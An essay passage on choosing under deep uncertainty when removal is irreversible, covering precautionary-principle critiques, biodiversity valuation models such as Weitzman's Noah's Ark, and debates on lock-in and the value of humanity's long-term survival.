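The argument from infinite harm is weaker, because almost any policy could have some tiny chance of contributing to ruin, including a ban. If every option has infinite expected harm, the calculation cannot rank them. Taleb and colleagues answer that some risks are practically zero, since life on Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. That supports leaving natural processes alone, but it gives little help in judging the risk of giving up a technology people have come to depend on.

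People who use this argument therefore need to show that ruin could spread from one choice and not from the other. Clearing one wood does not come close to meeting this condition. A gene drive released to eliminate a mosquito species is designed to spread, but critics would still have to explain how it could cause ruin rather than a serious but limited ecological loss.

### Whether precaution forbids everything

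Sunstein's objection that the precautionary principle leads in no direction is aimed at its strong versions. One example in Sunstein (2002), *The Paralyzing Principle*, is a proposal to reduce the arsenic allowed in American drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. In the worst case, the old limit might have caused over 100 deaths a year. The new limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives.

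Spending that much money could cause deaths by making people poorer, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death ranged from $7 million to $50 million. At the lowest figure, the new limit might cause as many as 30 deaths a year. Some families might also stop using the public water supply and dig wells that contain even more arsenic. A regulator who had to avoid every possible risk of death could neither change the limit nor leave it alone.

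Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle seems to give clear advice because people notice only some of the risks. Losses upset them more than missed gains, they tend to believe that nature is kind, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. Someone who fears a nuclear accident may not think about the coal a country would burn without nuclear power.

Defenders of the precautionary principle can reply that governments neglect long-term and environmental dangers, and that a principle that exaggerates these dangers might correct for this. Sunstein accepts that this sometimes works. But people may also neglect opposing interests, such as those of poor people who would benefit from cheaper food. He calls weak versions of the principle, like Rio's, unobjectionable.

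The objection is therefore decisive only against a principle that treats every possible harm alike. Gardiner's version avoids the objection when only one of two options could lead to an unacceptable outcome. When both could, as with the last stocks of smallpox virus, his conditions do not determine which option to choose, and people have to compare the dangers.

Martin Peterson makes a more formal objection in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). Suppose officials must always choose the action less likely to have a fatal outcome. One medical program has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a fatal epidemic and would otherwise cure a common disease. Another would cure almost nobody, but its chance of causing the epidemic is very slightly lower. The officials would have to choose the second program.

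Peterson thinks a reasonable rule should allow trade-offs, so that some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for a slightly worse prospect otherwise. The precautionary rule cannot allow this, because it always gives priority to even the smallest reduction in the fatal risk. He proves that the rule conflicts with a small set of conditions of this kind, which also require a consistent ranking of all the options.

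A defender can reject the condition about trade-offs, as Taleb and colleagues in effect do when they refuse to weigh ruin against any benefit. This refusal is easier to defend for human extinction than for a single death, since people accept a small risk of death whenever they drive. Bishop's standard and the Rio principle are less open to the objection because both take account of cost. But the more they allow people to balance risks against costs, the more they depend on the estimates that people were unable to make.

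### Good enough in most futures

Robust satisficing means choosing an action that does well enough across a wide range of plausible futures, rather than searching for the best action or focusing on the worst case. Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad examine the idea in *Tough Enough?* (2022), with reference to methods that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation for long-term policy. In these methods, analysts use a computer to test each policy in many possible futures, look for those in which it fails, and try to improve the policy.

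Suppose the owner in the running example wants an expected payoff of at least 9.5, and considers six possible probabilities that the structure is valuable: 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. Removing the structure now meets this target at all six probabilities, and waiting meets it at all but 0.5%. If she wants at least 11 instead, waiting meets the target at three of the probabilities, keeping the structure permanently meets it at one, and removing it now meets it at none. By this count, removal is the better choice for the lower target and waiting is better for the higher one.

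Mogensen and Thorstad discuss whether this method relies on hidden probabilities. An action that succeeds in five futures out of six seems attractive partly because readers assume that each future is about equally likely. If the owner added 0.6%, 0.7% and 0.8% to her list, waiting would meet the lower target in only five cases out of nine, although nothing about the structure would have changed. She therefore needs a reason for her list that does not depend on how finely she divided the range.

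They also ask why anyone should settle for a good enough action instead of looking for the most robust one. Voting theory offers one possible answer. If each future is treated as a voter who finds some actions acceptable, the action acceptable to the most voters can win. This makes sense when analysts trust their judgment that an outcome is acceptable more than they trust exact comparisons between outcomes. An owner with reliable payoffs, like those in the running example, has less reason to ignore that information.

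### Choosing a rule

The right rule depends on what the decision-maker does know, and each one requires her to defend something other than a single probability.

| What she knows | Suitable rule | What she has to defend |
|---|---|---|
| A range of probabilities that all favor the same action | Expected value | That the true chance lies in the range |
| A range that includes the break-even chance | The pessimistic rule, or the permissive rule with a fixed plan | The ends of the range, and her reason for pessimism or for her choice among the permitted actions |
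| The possible payoffs, all of them bearable, but no probabilities | Minimax regret | The payoffs and the lists of options and scenarios |
| That only some options could lead to an unbearable outcome, and that the gains from them matter little | Gardiner's restricted maximin | That the threat is realistic and the safe option really is safe |
| That one choice could cause ruin that spreads | Taleb and colleagues' ban | How the ruin could spread, and why the alternative does not carry a similar risk |
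| That a resource may not recover below some level | The safe minimum standard | Roughly where the danger begins, what protection costs and who should pay |
| Many plausible futures, with only rough estimates of the payoffs | Robust satisficing | The target and the choice of futures |

None of these rules covers an outcome missing from her list. If she suspects that the list is incomplete, she should prefer a plan that leaves her able to respond, provided she has some reason to expect worse surprises from removing the structure than from keeping it.

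She should also try more than one rule before arguing about which is correct. In the running example, maximin and the pessimistic rule favor removal only because waiting yields 1 less if the structure proves useless. If she could persuade the site's buyer to hold the original price for a year, removing a useless structure later would yield 10, the same as today. Waiting would then never be worse than removing it now and might be better by 50, so she could wait without settling which rule to use.

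## Choosing what to keep when not everything can be kept

The rules so far apply to one structure at a time. An owner with thousands of structures may be able to keep only some of them, and the value of each then depends on which others she keeps. Most research on this problem is about species, because conservation budgets are far too small to protect every species in danger.

### How substitutes lower the value of one more

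Suppose each species in a forest has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a cure worth $1 billion, and one source of the cure is enough. The chances are independent, and searching costs nothing. Simpson and Sedjo (1996), in *Investments in Biodiversity Prospecting and Incentives for Conservation*, derive a formula for what one more species adds. Leaving out their adjustment for delay, it is

added value = *p* × *V* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ

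where *p* is the chance that a species contains the cure, *V* is what the cure is worth, and *n* is the number of other species. The last factor is the chance that none of the others contains the cure. If one of them does, the extra species adds nothing.

| Number of species | Chance that at least one contains the cure | Value added by the last species |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | $991,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | $368,000 |
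| 5,000 | 99.3% | $6,700 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | $45 |

The 10,000 species together are worth almost the full $1 billion, but losing one would reduce that value by only $45. Simpson and Sedjo compare this to the old puzzle of diamonds and water. People need water far more than diamonds, but it costs less because there is so much of it.

Changing the odds that any given species is useful does not make an extra species much more valuable. Resources for the Future's *Biodiversity Prospecting* explains that if useful species are common, an extra one is probably a duplicate, and if they are rare, it probably contains nothing useful. With 10,000 species and a cure worth $1 billion, an extra species is worth at most about $37,000, whatever the odds.

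The $45 figure applies only to small losses. If 9,000 of the 10,000 species disappeared, the expected loss would be $368 million, or about $41,000 per species. An official who approved 9,000 extinctions one at a time, counting $45 for each, would record a loss of only $405,000. She needs to recalculate the figure as species disappear, just as an owner who removes several structures needs to repeat her tests.

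### What drug discovery makes a hectare worth

In the 1990s, several authors hoped that drug companies would pay to protect habitats where they could search for new compounds (bioprospecting). Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, estimated how much a company would pay to save one more hectare. Even in western Ecuador, the most valuable of the 18 species-rich regions they considered, a company would pay only about $21.

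Rausser and Small (2000), in *Valuing Research Leads*, objected that nobody searches for drugs at random. Researchers use ecology, past discoveries and the knowledge of traditional healers to decide where to look first, and a promising lead can save them many tests. Suppose a company has one plant with a 50% chance of containing the compound it wants, and an unlimited supply of other plants with a 1% chance each. Without the promising plant, it would need 100 tests on average. Starting with that plant reduces the average to 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 51. The plant is worth the cost of 49 tests, even though the company would eventually have found the compound without it.

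In a simulation, Rausser and Small valued the best land at about $9,000 a hectare, over 400 times the earlier figure. They presented this value as an illustration, not a rigorous estimate, but it suggested that bioprospecting could pay for conservation after all.

Costello and Ward (2007), in *Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation*, checked whether a better search explained the difference. They kept Rausser and Small's other assumptions and changed only the order of the tests. This hardly changed the value of a hectare in western Ecuador, which was $9,177 if the company tested the best leads first, $8,836 if it tested them in random order, and $8,455 if it left the best until last.

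Costello and Ward then changed the assumptions behind the $21 one by one until they reached the $9,177.

| Change to the earlier calculation | Effect on the value of a hectare |
|---|---|
| Count 39,605 species as possible sources instead of 250,000 | × 12.5 |
| Let the number of leads grow in proportion to the area | × 4 |
| Assume about 26 searches a year instead of 11 | × 2.5 |
| Cut the cost of testing a species from $3,600 to $914 | × 2.5 |
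| Include a small coding error in the discounting | × 1.1 |
| Let some regions be more promising than others | × 1.2 |
| Test the most promising leads first | × 1.04 |

The biggest change is in the number of substitutes. The chance that all the others fail and the last one matters is only about 5% with 250,000 species, but about 62% with 39,605. The next factor reflects a biological rule of thumb that the number of species grows more slowly than the area. Under Simpson and colleagues' assumptions, an extra hectare adds species at only a quarter of the region's average density.

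Costello and Ward also collected their own evidence for each assumption. Their average estimate for the most species-rich region was $1.23 a hectare, and the most favorable combination of assumptions gave about $300. When they assumed some species were much more promising than others, the average rose to $14. They concluded that drug companies have little reason to pay for much conservation. Rausser and Small were right that a good lead can be valuable, but their $9,000 estimate came mostly from other assumptions.

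Costello and Ward also found that the value of land would rise if most species disappeared. If only 62,500 plant species were left, their average estimate for the best land would be about $700 a hectare. Drug companies might pay to protect some of that land, but only after a mass extinction.

All these estimates cover what a company would pay, so they leave out much of the benefit to patients and everything else a forest does. A low figure for drug discovery is therefore a reason to look for other arguments for conservation and other ways to pay for it, as Resources for the Future recommends.

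### Weitzman's Noah's Ark

A conservation agency usually cares about more than drugs, and its projects differ in cost and in how much they help. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, imagined Noah with too little room for every species and derived a formula for deciding which to take first. Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier (2014), in *Conservation priorities when species interact*, write it as

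*R* = (*D* + *U*) × Δ*P* / *C*

- *R* is the species' rank, and a higher number means higher priority.
- *D* is its distinctiveness, or how much it adds to the diversity of the whole collection.
- *U* is its direct usefulness or appeal. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019) gives the examples of pandas, which are cute, and goats, which are useful.
- Δ*P* is how much the project raises the species' chance of survival.
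- *C* is what the project costs.

Suppose an agency has $6 million to spend on the three species below. The figures are invented, and *D*, *U* and *C* are in millions of dollars.

| Species | *D* | *U* | Δ*P* | *C* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A frog with no close relatives | 40 | 0 | 10% | 2 | 2.0 |
| A popular garden lily | 5 | 25 | 20% | 4 | 1.5 |
| A much-loved crane | 10 | 50 | 5% | 3 | 1.0 |

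The agency should protect the frog and the lily, for an expected benefit of 4 + 6 = 10. The crane is worth the most if it survives, but the money would do little to save it. If the agency ranked the species by worth alone, it would protect the crane and the frog and have $1 million left for the lily. Assuming that a quarter of the lily project does a quarter of the good, the total expected benefit would be only 8.5.

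Weitzman also showed that the best policy in his model is extreme. Noah fully protects some species, partially protects at most one, and leaves the rest unprotected. Concentrating protection in this way can be safer than spreading it evenly. Suppose two species have exactly the same genes of interest, and each has a 50% chance of survival. If Noah makes one species completely safe, the genes are certain to survive. If he spreads the same effort evenly, each species has a 75% chance of survival, and there is a 1 in 16 chance that both die out and the genes are lost.

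This result depends on each extra percentage point in a species' chance of survival costing the same. Protection often gets more expensive as a species becomes safer, as Courtois and colleagues note for threatened Australian birds. Making several species fairly safe may then be better than making one completely safe.

The formula is also only an approximation, because a species' distinctiveness depends on which others survive. If the frog had a close relative that was certain to survive, *D* would be much lower. And the formula ignores how species affect each other, so it suits a zoo or a gene bank better than a forest.

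Courtois and colleagues add these effects. Suppose a predator is worth 11 and its prey 10, and protecting either costs the same and directly raises its chance of survival by the same amount. Weitzman's formula ranks the predator first. But suppose each point added to the prey's chance of survival raises the predator's by half a point, while each point added to the predator's lowers the prey's by 0.2 points. Protecting the prey then scores 10 + 0.5 × 11 = 15.5, and protecting the predator scores 11 − 0.2 × 10 = 9. Further feedback between the two species changes both scores in the same proportion, so the agency should protect the prey first.

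Agencies rarely know these effects so exactly, but according to Courtois and colleagues, the ranking has still changed conservation spending in New Zealand.

### Evolutionary history as a measure of options

To use Weitzman's formula, an agency needs a way to measure distinctiveness. In *What to Preserve*, his 1993 paper on cranes, Weitzman describes diversity as "collective dissimilarity". He remarks that people who say they want to save the whooping crane for the sake of diversity often mean that it is beautiful or majestic. In the later formula, those qualities belong in *U*.

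The biologist Daniel Faith proposed phylogenetic diversity in 1992 as a measure of the total length of the branches that connect a group of species on the evolutionary tree. Biologists often measure this length in millions of years. Suppose species A and B separated 2 million years ago, and their shared lineage separated from that of species C 30 million years ago. The branches add up to 62 million years: 2 for A alone, 2 for B alone, 28 that A and B share, and 30 for C.

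Losing A or B alone removes 2 million years of history, while losing C removes 30 million. But losing both A and B removes 32 million, because the branch they shared is lost too. An agency that can save only two of the three should therefore save C and either A or B.

Faith uses this measure because species gain new features as they evolve. A longer total branch length should therefore mean more features, including some whose value nobody has recognized. If so, an agency could preserve future options without predicting which ones people will want.

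How well this works is uncertain. Species also lose features, as *Neutral phylogenetic models and their role in tree-based biodiversity measures* points out. Some birds, for example, no longer fly. Mazel, Pennell and colleagues (2018), in *Prioritizing phylogenetic diversity captures functional diversity unreliably*, tested the measure on more than 15,000 vertebrate species. They compared the variety of traits, such as body size and diet, in sets of species chosen for their evolutionary history with the variety in random sets. The chosen sets had 18% more variety on average, but less than the random sets in over a third of the comparisons.

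Owen, Gumbs and colleagues (2019), in *Global conservation of phylogenetic diversity captures more than just functional diversity*, replied that phylogenetic diversity is meant to capture features of all kinds, not only the traits ecologists study. That is a fair point, but it makes the measure harder to test, because researchers can't count features they haven't noticed.

One way to test a selection method when future uses are unknown is to pretend that known uses are still undiscovered. *Conserving avian evolutionary history can effectively safeguard future benefits for people* (2023) chose birds by their evolutionary history and then checked how many of them people use. This method did better than random choice in more than half of the tests.

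Evidence from plants also partly supports the measure. Molina-Venegas (2021), in *Conserving evolutionarily distinct species is critical to safeguard human well-being*, found that closely related plants often provide few and similar benefits, so people need many separate lineages to keep a wide range of uses. However, records of these uses are incomplete. *A global database of plant services for humankind* lists at least one use for only a third of 13,489 plant genera and reports that traditional knowledge is poorly documented.

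Phylogenetic diversity is probably most useful when an agency knows little else about the species. An agency with good evidence that a particular plant is valuable should not give it up just because it has many relatives.

### Duplicates as insurance

Two species that do the same job today may not both be able to do it next year. In their 1981 book *Extinction*, the biologists Paul and Anne Ehrlich compared species to the rivets in an aircraft. In their analogy, a passenger sees a workman prying rivets out of the wing. The workman tells him not to worry, because many rivets are already out and the wing has not fallen off.

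The story shows why past removals are weak evidence that the next one is safe, but it treats all species as alike. In 1992, the ecologist Brian Walker suggested grouping species by what they do in an ecosystem and giving priority to functions that only one or a few species perform. By this reasoning, the only animal that spreads a tree's seeds may matter more than one of twenty similar grasses.

In 1999, Walker and two colleagues compared lightly and heavily grazed land in Australia. Several plants that were common on the lightly grazed land had become scarce or disappeared under heavy grazing. In most cases, a similar plant that was rare on the lightly grazed land had become more common. Anyone who had removed the rare plants beforehand as duplicates would have lost these replacements.

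Shigeo Yachi and Michel Loreau worked out this idea mathematically in 1999 and called it the insurance hypothesis. Suppose one grass produces 10 tons of hay in a wet year and 2 in a dry one, while another produces 2 in a wet year and 10 in a dry one. If wet and dry years are equally common, either grass alone averages 6 tons a year. If each always covers half the field, the farmer gets 6 tons every year. If the better-suited grass takes over the field each year, she gets 10. The second grass can therefore make the harvest steadier and sometimes larger. If both grasses did badly in dry years, adding the second would not protect her against drought.

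Field experiments broadly support the hypothesis. After a severe drought in Minnesota in the late 1980s, David Tilman and John Downing found that growth had fallen less in grassland plots with more species. Critics pointed out that fertilizer had caused many of the differences in the number of species, and might have affected the result in other ways. Tilman and his colleagues then sowed plots with one to 16 species. Over a decade, total growth was steadier in the plots with more species, even though growth in individual species fluctuated more.

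In 2011, Forest Isbell and colleagues combined results from 17 grassland experiments and found that 84% of the 147 plant species studied improved ecosystem functioning at least once. Different species mattered in different years, places and conditions. As with the yeast genes, many of these species would have looked useless if tested under only one set of conditions.

But this does not show that every species is necessary. According to *Ecosystem Functions across Trophic Levels Are Linked to Functional and Phylogenetic Diversity*, most experiments find that each additional species improves an ecosystem's functioning less than the one before. These experiments also cover far fewer species than a tropical forest contains.

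Insurance has diminishing returns too. If each plant species that does a certain job has an independent 20% chance of dying out in a drought, the chance of losing them all is 20% with one species, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. If all three have shallow roots and die together, the chance is still 20%. Adding a deep-rooted species with an independent 20% risk would cut it to 4%. Before treating a species as a spare, an agency should ask how many of its substitutes would survive a drought or disease that killed it.

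### Whether possible use is reason enough

In *What Is Biodiversity?* (2008), the philosophers James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny argue that option value is a good reason to conserve biodiversity. As people's needs and knowledge change, some species will become valuable, but nobody can predict which ones or how, so it is prudent to keep a wide variety. This argument can justify protecting species with no known use, without assuming that species have value in themselves.

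The main objection to keeping something because it might be useful one day is that almost anything might be. The land under a forest might become the site of a hospital, and the money spent on saving a beetle could pay for medical research. A possible benefit therefore cannot justify keeping everything, especially when saving one species leaves less money for another. The safe minimum standard has a similar problem, because protecting every species may cost too much even if the cost of protecting each one is acceptable.

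Maclaurin and Sterelny's argument supports keeping a variety of species more strongly than it supports keeping every species. Money is flexible too, but it cannot buy back an extinct species, so there is good reason to keep some of each broad kind. The argument gives much less reason to keep a species when many close substitutes for it remain.

The running example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an owner has 100 such structures. Each has an independent 10% chance of being able to meet the same future need, which is worth 60, and one useful structure is enough. If she has already decided to keep *n* structures until she learns more, keeping another costs her 1 and adds an expected

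5.1 × 0.9ⁿ

This is more than 1 only for the first 16 structures, so she should keep 16 for now and remove the other 84. If each structure might meet a different need, she should keep all 100, because waiting gains her 4.1 on each. If they are copies, either all useful or all useless, she should keep one, and perhaps a spare in case of an accident.

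## Decisions about humanity's long-term future

Conservation agencies can rank species partly by how many substitutes each one has. Humanity has no known substitute, and nobody could bring it back from extinction. Philosophers who write about the long-term future therefore apply the reasoning about irreversible removal to human survival and to lock-in, which is any state of the world that later generations cannot change.

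### What delay costs

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of other star systems. The Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay would mean losing more than 10 trillion potential lives. This seems to make speed more important than almost anything else.

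Bostrom instead concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation could flourish for a billion years and each year is worth the same, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of the total, which is as bad as a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of losing everything. He defines existential risk as the risk of an event that would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, writers who use that phrase today usually mean the loss from never expanding, or from expanding badly, rather than the loss from delay.

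In the running example, waiting reduces the gain from removal by a tenth. On the assumptions above, waiting a thousand years would lose only a millionth of what is at stake, so even a tiny improvement in the final decision could justify the delay. But the wait has to be safe. A one-in-10,000 risk of extinction each year would give humanity nearly a 10% chance of dying out during that time.

### Keeping the ability to find out

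In a 2013 article, "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", Bostrom added an argument that does not depend on counting future lives. He argued that because people are deeply uncertain about what ultimately matters, they should preserve, and if possible improve, humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and to steer the future towards it. As with Kreps's menus, people have a reason to keep several futures open even if they don't know which one they will want.

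The philosopher Toby Ord turned this into a rough plan in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Humanity would first bring existential risk down to a low level and keep it there, so that waiting would be less dangerous. It would then hold a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, on what kind of future would be best, and commit to a particular future only after that. Ordinary life would go on in the meantime, and people would avoid only steps that might fix large parts of the future before they were confident about them.

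The philosopher William MacAskill argued against early lock-in in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Many past societies accepted slavery, and if one of them had been able to make its values permanent, slavery might never have ended. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that people at each stage of moral change tend to think their own values are obviously correct. A generation's confidence in its values is therefore poor evidence that it has no more to learn about morality.

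### How a choice could become permanent

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the AI research organisation Forethought, MacAskill argues that the effects of a bad decision might never wear off, even though no ruler or moral code has lasted for ever so far. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always leaves the ball in one slot. Rulers have lost control of the future because they die, because they cannot choose their successors' values, and because inventions, rebellions and rival states upset their plans. He thinks new technology could remove each of these obstacles.

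His main example involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can. A dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and the army, and store copies of it in several places. That power could later reload a stored copy to check that the working versions still had the original goals. Settling space might also lock in the distribution of power. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever gets them first could keep them indefinitely.

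MacAskill adopts a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, on which some feature of the future is locked in once uncertainty about how it will eventually turn out has fallen sharply. A society can still change after lock-in in this sense. The decisive moment may come early, because a government that is secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for another 20, and then use those 20 to gain another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

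He expects the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes differ) to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) puts the chance of lock-in this century at least as high as the chance of extinction. These figures are personal judgments about institutions that do not yet exist, and they depend heavily on AGI arriving and speeding up technology. But the argument holds even if the chance of lock-in is only modest, because the effects of a mistake would last so long.

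The 2026 paper also shows how a measure against extinction could cause lock-in. Suppose terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk but permanently make society more authoritarian and less diverse, lowering the value of the future by 5%. If the future is otherwise worth 100, refusing the government has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 = 99, and accepting it has an expected value of 95. People who looked only at the risk of catastrophe would accept it and lose 4 in expected value. Accepting would be the better choice if the risk from terrorism were above 5%.

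Bostrom has suggested that focusing on existential risk works best if likely futures are either very good or very bad, because small improvements then hardly matter. Forethought doubts that likely futures are all so extreme. For example, groups with different values might divide the stars among themselves, and any proportion of the stars could then be used well or badly.

### Whether survivors could correct a bad future

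Option value seems to be a reason to prevent extinction, even for people who doubt that the future will be good. The future could contain more suffering than happiness, especially if it includes vast numbers of beings that nobody in power cares about. *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future* (Rozendal, 2019) discusses MacAskill's 2014 version of this argument, which is that if humanity survives, it can still choose later to let itself die out or, more realistically, to become much smaller, while extinction now would rule out any later choice.

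Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100, and extinction counts as 0. Suppose also that if the future is going badly, survivors will notice and bring its value up to 0 with probability *q*, either by stopping or by repairing the worst of it. Survival is then worth

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × (1 − *q*) × 100 = 50*q*

If survivors could not correct a bad future, survival and extinction would have equal value on these figures. The whole 50*q* comes from what survivors might learn and do, so it is a form of quasi-option value.

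If the chance of a bad future is 60%, survival is worth 40 − 60 × (1 − *q*), which is better than extinction only if *q* is above one third. The table gives the threshold for other assumptions, with a good future worth 100 in each row.

| Chance of a bad future | Value of a bad future | *q* must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −100 | 0% |
| 60% | −100 | 33% |
| 80% | −100 | 75% |
| 50% | −1,000 | 90% |

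People who are able to end a bad future could also end a good one. Rozendal notes that a small group might drive humanity extinct even though humanity's prospects were excellent. If survivors mistakenly gave up a good future with probability *e*, survival in the evenly balanced case would be worth only 50 × (*q* − *e*).

### Where the power to correct is missing

Lukas Gloor, who writes about reducing future suffering, argued in 2018 that this reasoning fails where people most need it. If careful, altruistic people control the future, most of the bad outcomes will already have been avoided. He worries about the futures in which such people have lost control.

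*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from Rozendal's thesis, sets out the same objection by dividing possible descendants according to whether they are able to change course and whether they want to. Option value exists only if they are both able and willing, but a humanity that is wise and well coordinated will rarely have created a terrible future. Rozendal accepts that there could be exceptions, such as a capable society discovering that its future would be bad for reasons it could not repair.

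An example shows how much this matters. Suppose good stewards govern half of all possible futures and careless or cruel rulers govern the other half. Under good stewards, 10% of futures are bad, and the stewards correct nine out of ten of those. Under bad rulers, 90% are bad, and nobody corrects any of them. Half of all futures are still bad. Someone who averaged the power to correct across all futures would put *q* at 45% and survival at 22.5. But only 9% of the bad futures have good stewards who would correct them:

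*q* = (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.5 = 9%

Survival is therefore worth 4.5, a fifth as much.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz largely accept this objection. They consider whether future people might decide against settling space if it would do more harm than good. Future people would make that decision better than people today only if they had better values, understood the consequences better, or were more willing to act on moral reasons. To carry it out, they would have to do well enough on all three. They might also have to resist strong economic incentives and stop every group that wanted to leave, because a single group could begin settlement.

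In their model, option value is 0.07 if the value of the future has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9. If that range describes a bell curve centred on zero, the ability to avoid every bad future would be worth about 0.22. Their estimate is about a third of that, so option value is modest but not negligible. Gloor also accepts that option value makes preventing extinction somewhat more important, partly because later generations may discover new considerations.

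### Other reasons to prefer survival

Brauner and Grosse-Holz still conclude that preventing extinction is good in expectation, but for other reasons. One is that future people are unlikely to want exactly what we would, on reflection, consider bad. They may agree with us, or care about things that seem pointless to us, such as building huge monuments, but very few would value misery. So if they have powerful technology, more of its deliberate uses should be good than bad.

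The weak point is harm that nobody intends. Factory farmers want to produce cheap meat, not to hurt animals, but the animals still suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz found a similar problem when they imagined today's world spreading into space. Their estimate of overall welfare was positive if they weighted each creature's welfare by its number of neurons, but negative if they used the square root of that number, which gives more weight to small wild animals. Their more general argument about preferences seems to make survival more promising, but it cannot rule out side effects this large.

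Their other main reason is that if humans went extinct, another species could evolve on Earth and build a civilisation, or aliens could settle this part of space. MacAskill's essay for Forethought puts the chance of another civilisation evolving on Earth at more than 50% if most other mammals survive, and the chance of aliens settling this part of space at around 50%. If the two chances were independent and 50% each, and either civilisation would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction would preserve only a quarter of the value it first seemed to.

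Replacements have the opposite effect for someone who is pessimistic about humanity and expects other civilisations to be worse. Suppose bad human futures have a 60% chance, as before, but extinction would lead to replacements worth −10 on average instead of 0. Survival is then better if *q* is above one sixth, instead of one third. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think human survival is preferable because other civilisations would probably share fewer of our considered values. But nobody has observed another civilisation, so this is more a reasonable guess than a finding.

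The objection about bad rulers matters more for deciding what to work on. In the example with good stewards and bad rulers, raising the share of futures under good stewards from 50% to 60% would increase the value of survival from 4.5 to 21.4. Reducing the risk of extinction by ten percentage points would add only 0.45. The gap is this large because the good and bad futures in the example nearly cancel out. If the average future were worth 50, the same reduction in risk would add 5. People who are unsure whether the future will be good thus have a strong reason to improve it as well as to ensure that it happens.

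### Whether a long reflection could stay temporary

The economist Robin Hanson criticised the long reflection in a 2021 blog post. Societies constantly make small changes that add up to something nobody could reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries, he argued, would take something close to a world government, with far more control over people's lives than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic would require. People might also get used to endless discussion and come to prefer it. If ending the reflection required a broad consensus, a small group could block it for ever.

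This is a serious objection to a reflection that forbids all lasting change, but Ord wants people to postpone only the steps that could permanently determine much of the future. Some authority would still have to decide which steps those are and stop people from taking them. MacAskill's point about escape velocity applies to that authority too, because it could use its temporary powers to prepare for permanent ones. In his 2022 book, MacAskill acknowledges the paradox that a society may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of its values.

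Forethought suggests measures that would need less power. For example, governments could temporarily ban the acquisition of resources in space and write major treaties so that they expire unless the parties renew them. An expiry clause reverses the problem Hanson describes, because a minority could then block a pause from continuing rather than from ending. That makes a permanent pause less likely, but also makes it easier for an impatient country to end a useful one.

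Some kinds of lock-in might come too soon for any such reflection. If a few groups settle distant stars first, signals between them could take thousands of years, which would make it very hard for them to agree on anything. A pause on settlement would therefore have to begin before settlement was possible, when few people would see the need for it.

### Whom waiting favors

A pause to keep options open usually leaves today's governments and owners in place, so it isn't neutral. If officials eventually auction rights to the stars, the richest bidders will do best, so a pause that preserves today's distribution of wealth may also influence who gets those rights. People who benefit from present arrangements can call every major reform irreversible and ask for more time to think.

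Waiting also causes harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, in conditions that probably make their lives not worth living. If humanity left those farms running while it reflected for 200 years, it would do enormous harm, and the animals alive now could not benefit from any better decision it reached.

Preserving options does not have to mean preserving institutions, however. A better test is whether later generations could reconsider a change. If a parliament abolishes factory farming, a later one can bring it back, but a ruler who abolishes elections may make sure that nobody can restore them. By this test, some existing institutions deserve no protection, because they prevent people from criticising or replacing those in power. Democracies and free universities do better, but option value does not justify everything they do.

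The test is harder to apply when those who lose cannot speak for themselves. A law denying rights to digital minds might stay in place even if it could formally be repealed. If their owners designed them never to object, the people with the power to repeal it might never hear a reason to do so. MacAskill warns that designing beings to accept the prevailing morality could remove one source of moral progress, which is that each new generation partly makes up its own mind.

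### How moral uncertainty adds value to waiting

Waiting can help people learn facts, such as whether a digital mind can suffer. It may also help them decide which moral view to act on. Suppose they must commit the resources of space to one of two plans, and they think the first has a 60% chance of being morally right and the second a 40% chance. The right plan is worth 100 and the wrong one 0, so committing to the first plan now has an expected value of 60. If their descendants would have an 80% chance of identifying the right plan, leaving the decision to them has an expected value of 80, minus whatever value is lost by delaying.

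This gain depends on future people being better judges. If moral views drifted at random, future people would choose correctly half the time, and waiting would be worth only 50. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that future people may judge better because they may be more intelligent, have more time to think, and know more about other beings' experiences. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz also accept that moral intuitions may depend on where people start and may not converge. No later observation shows which plan was morally right in the way that a flood shows whether a wall was necessary, so it is hard to tell whether moral views have improved or only changed.

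A ruler who lives indefinitely and hears no opposing arguments would be especially unlikely to learn. A society with open debate and divided power at least lets people who have noticed a mistake tell others. Anyone who wants to wait so that moral learning can happen should therefore care about the conditions for it, because a pause under censorship may be useless. Waiting also has limits. Rozendal's thesis argues that people cannot wait for all moral uncertainty and disagreement to disappear, since doing nothing is also a choice.

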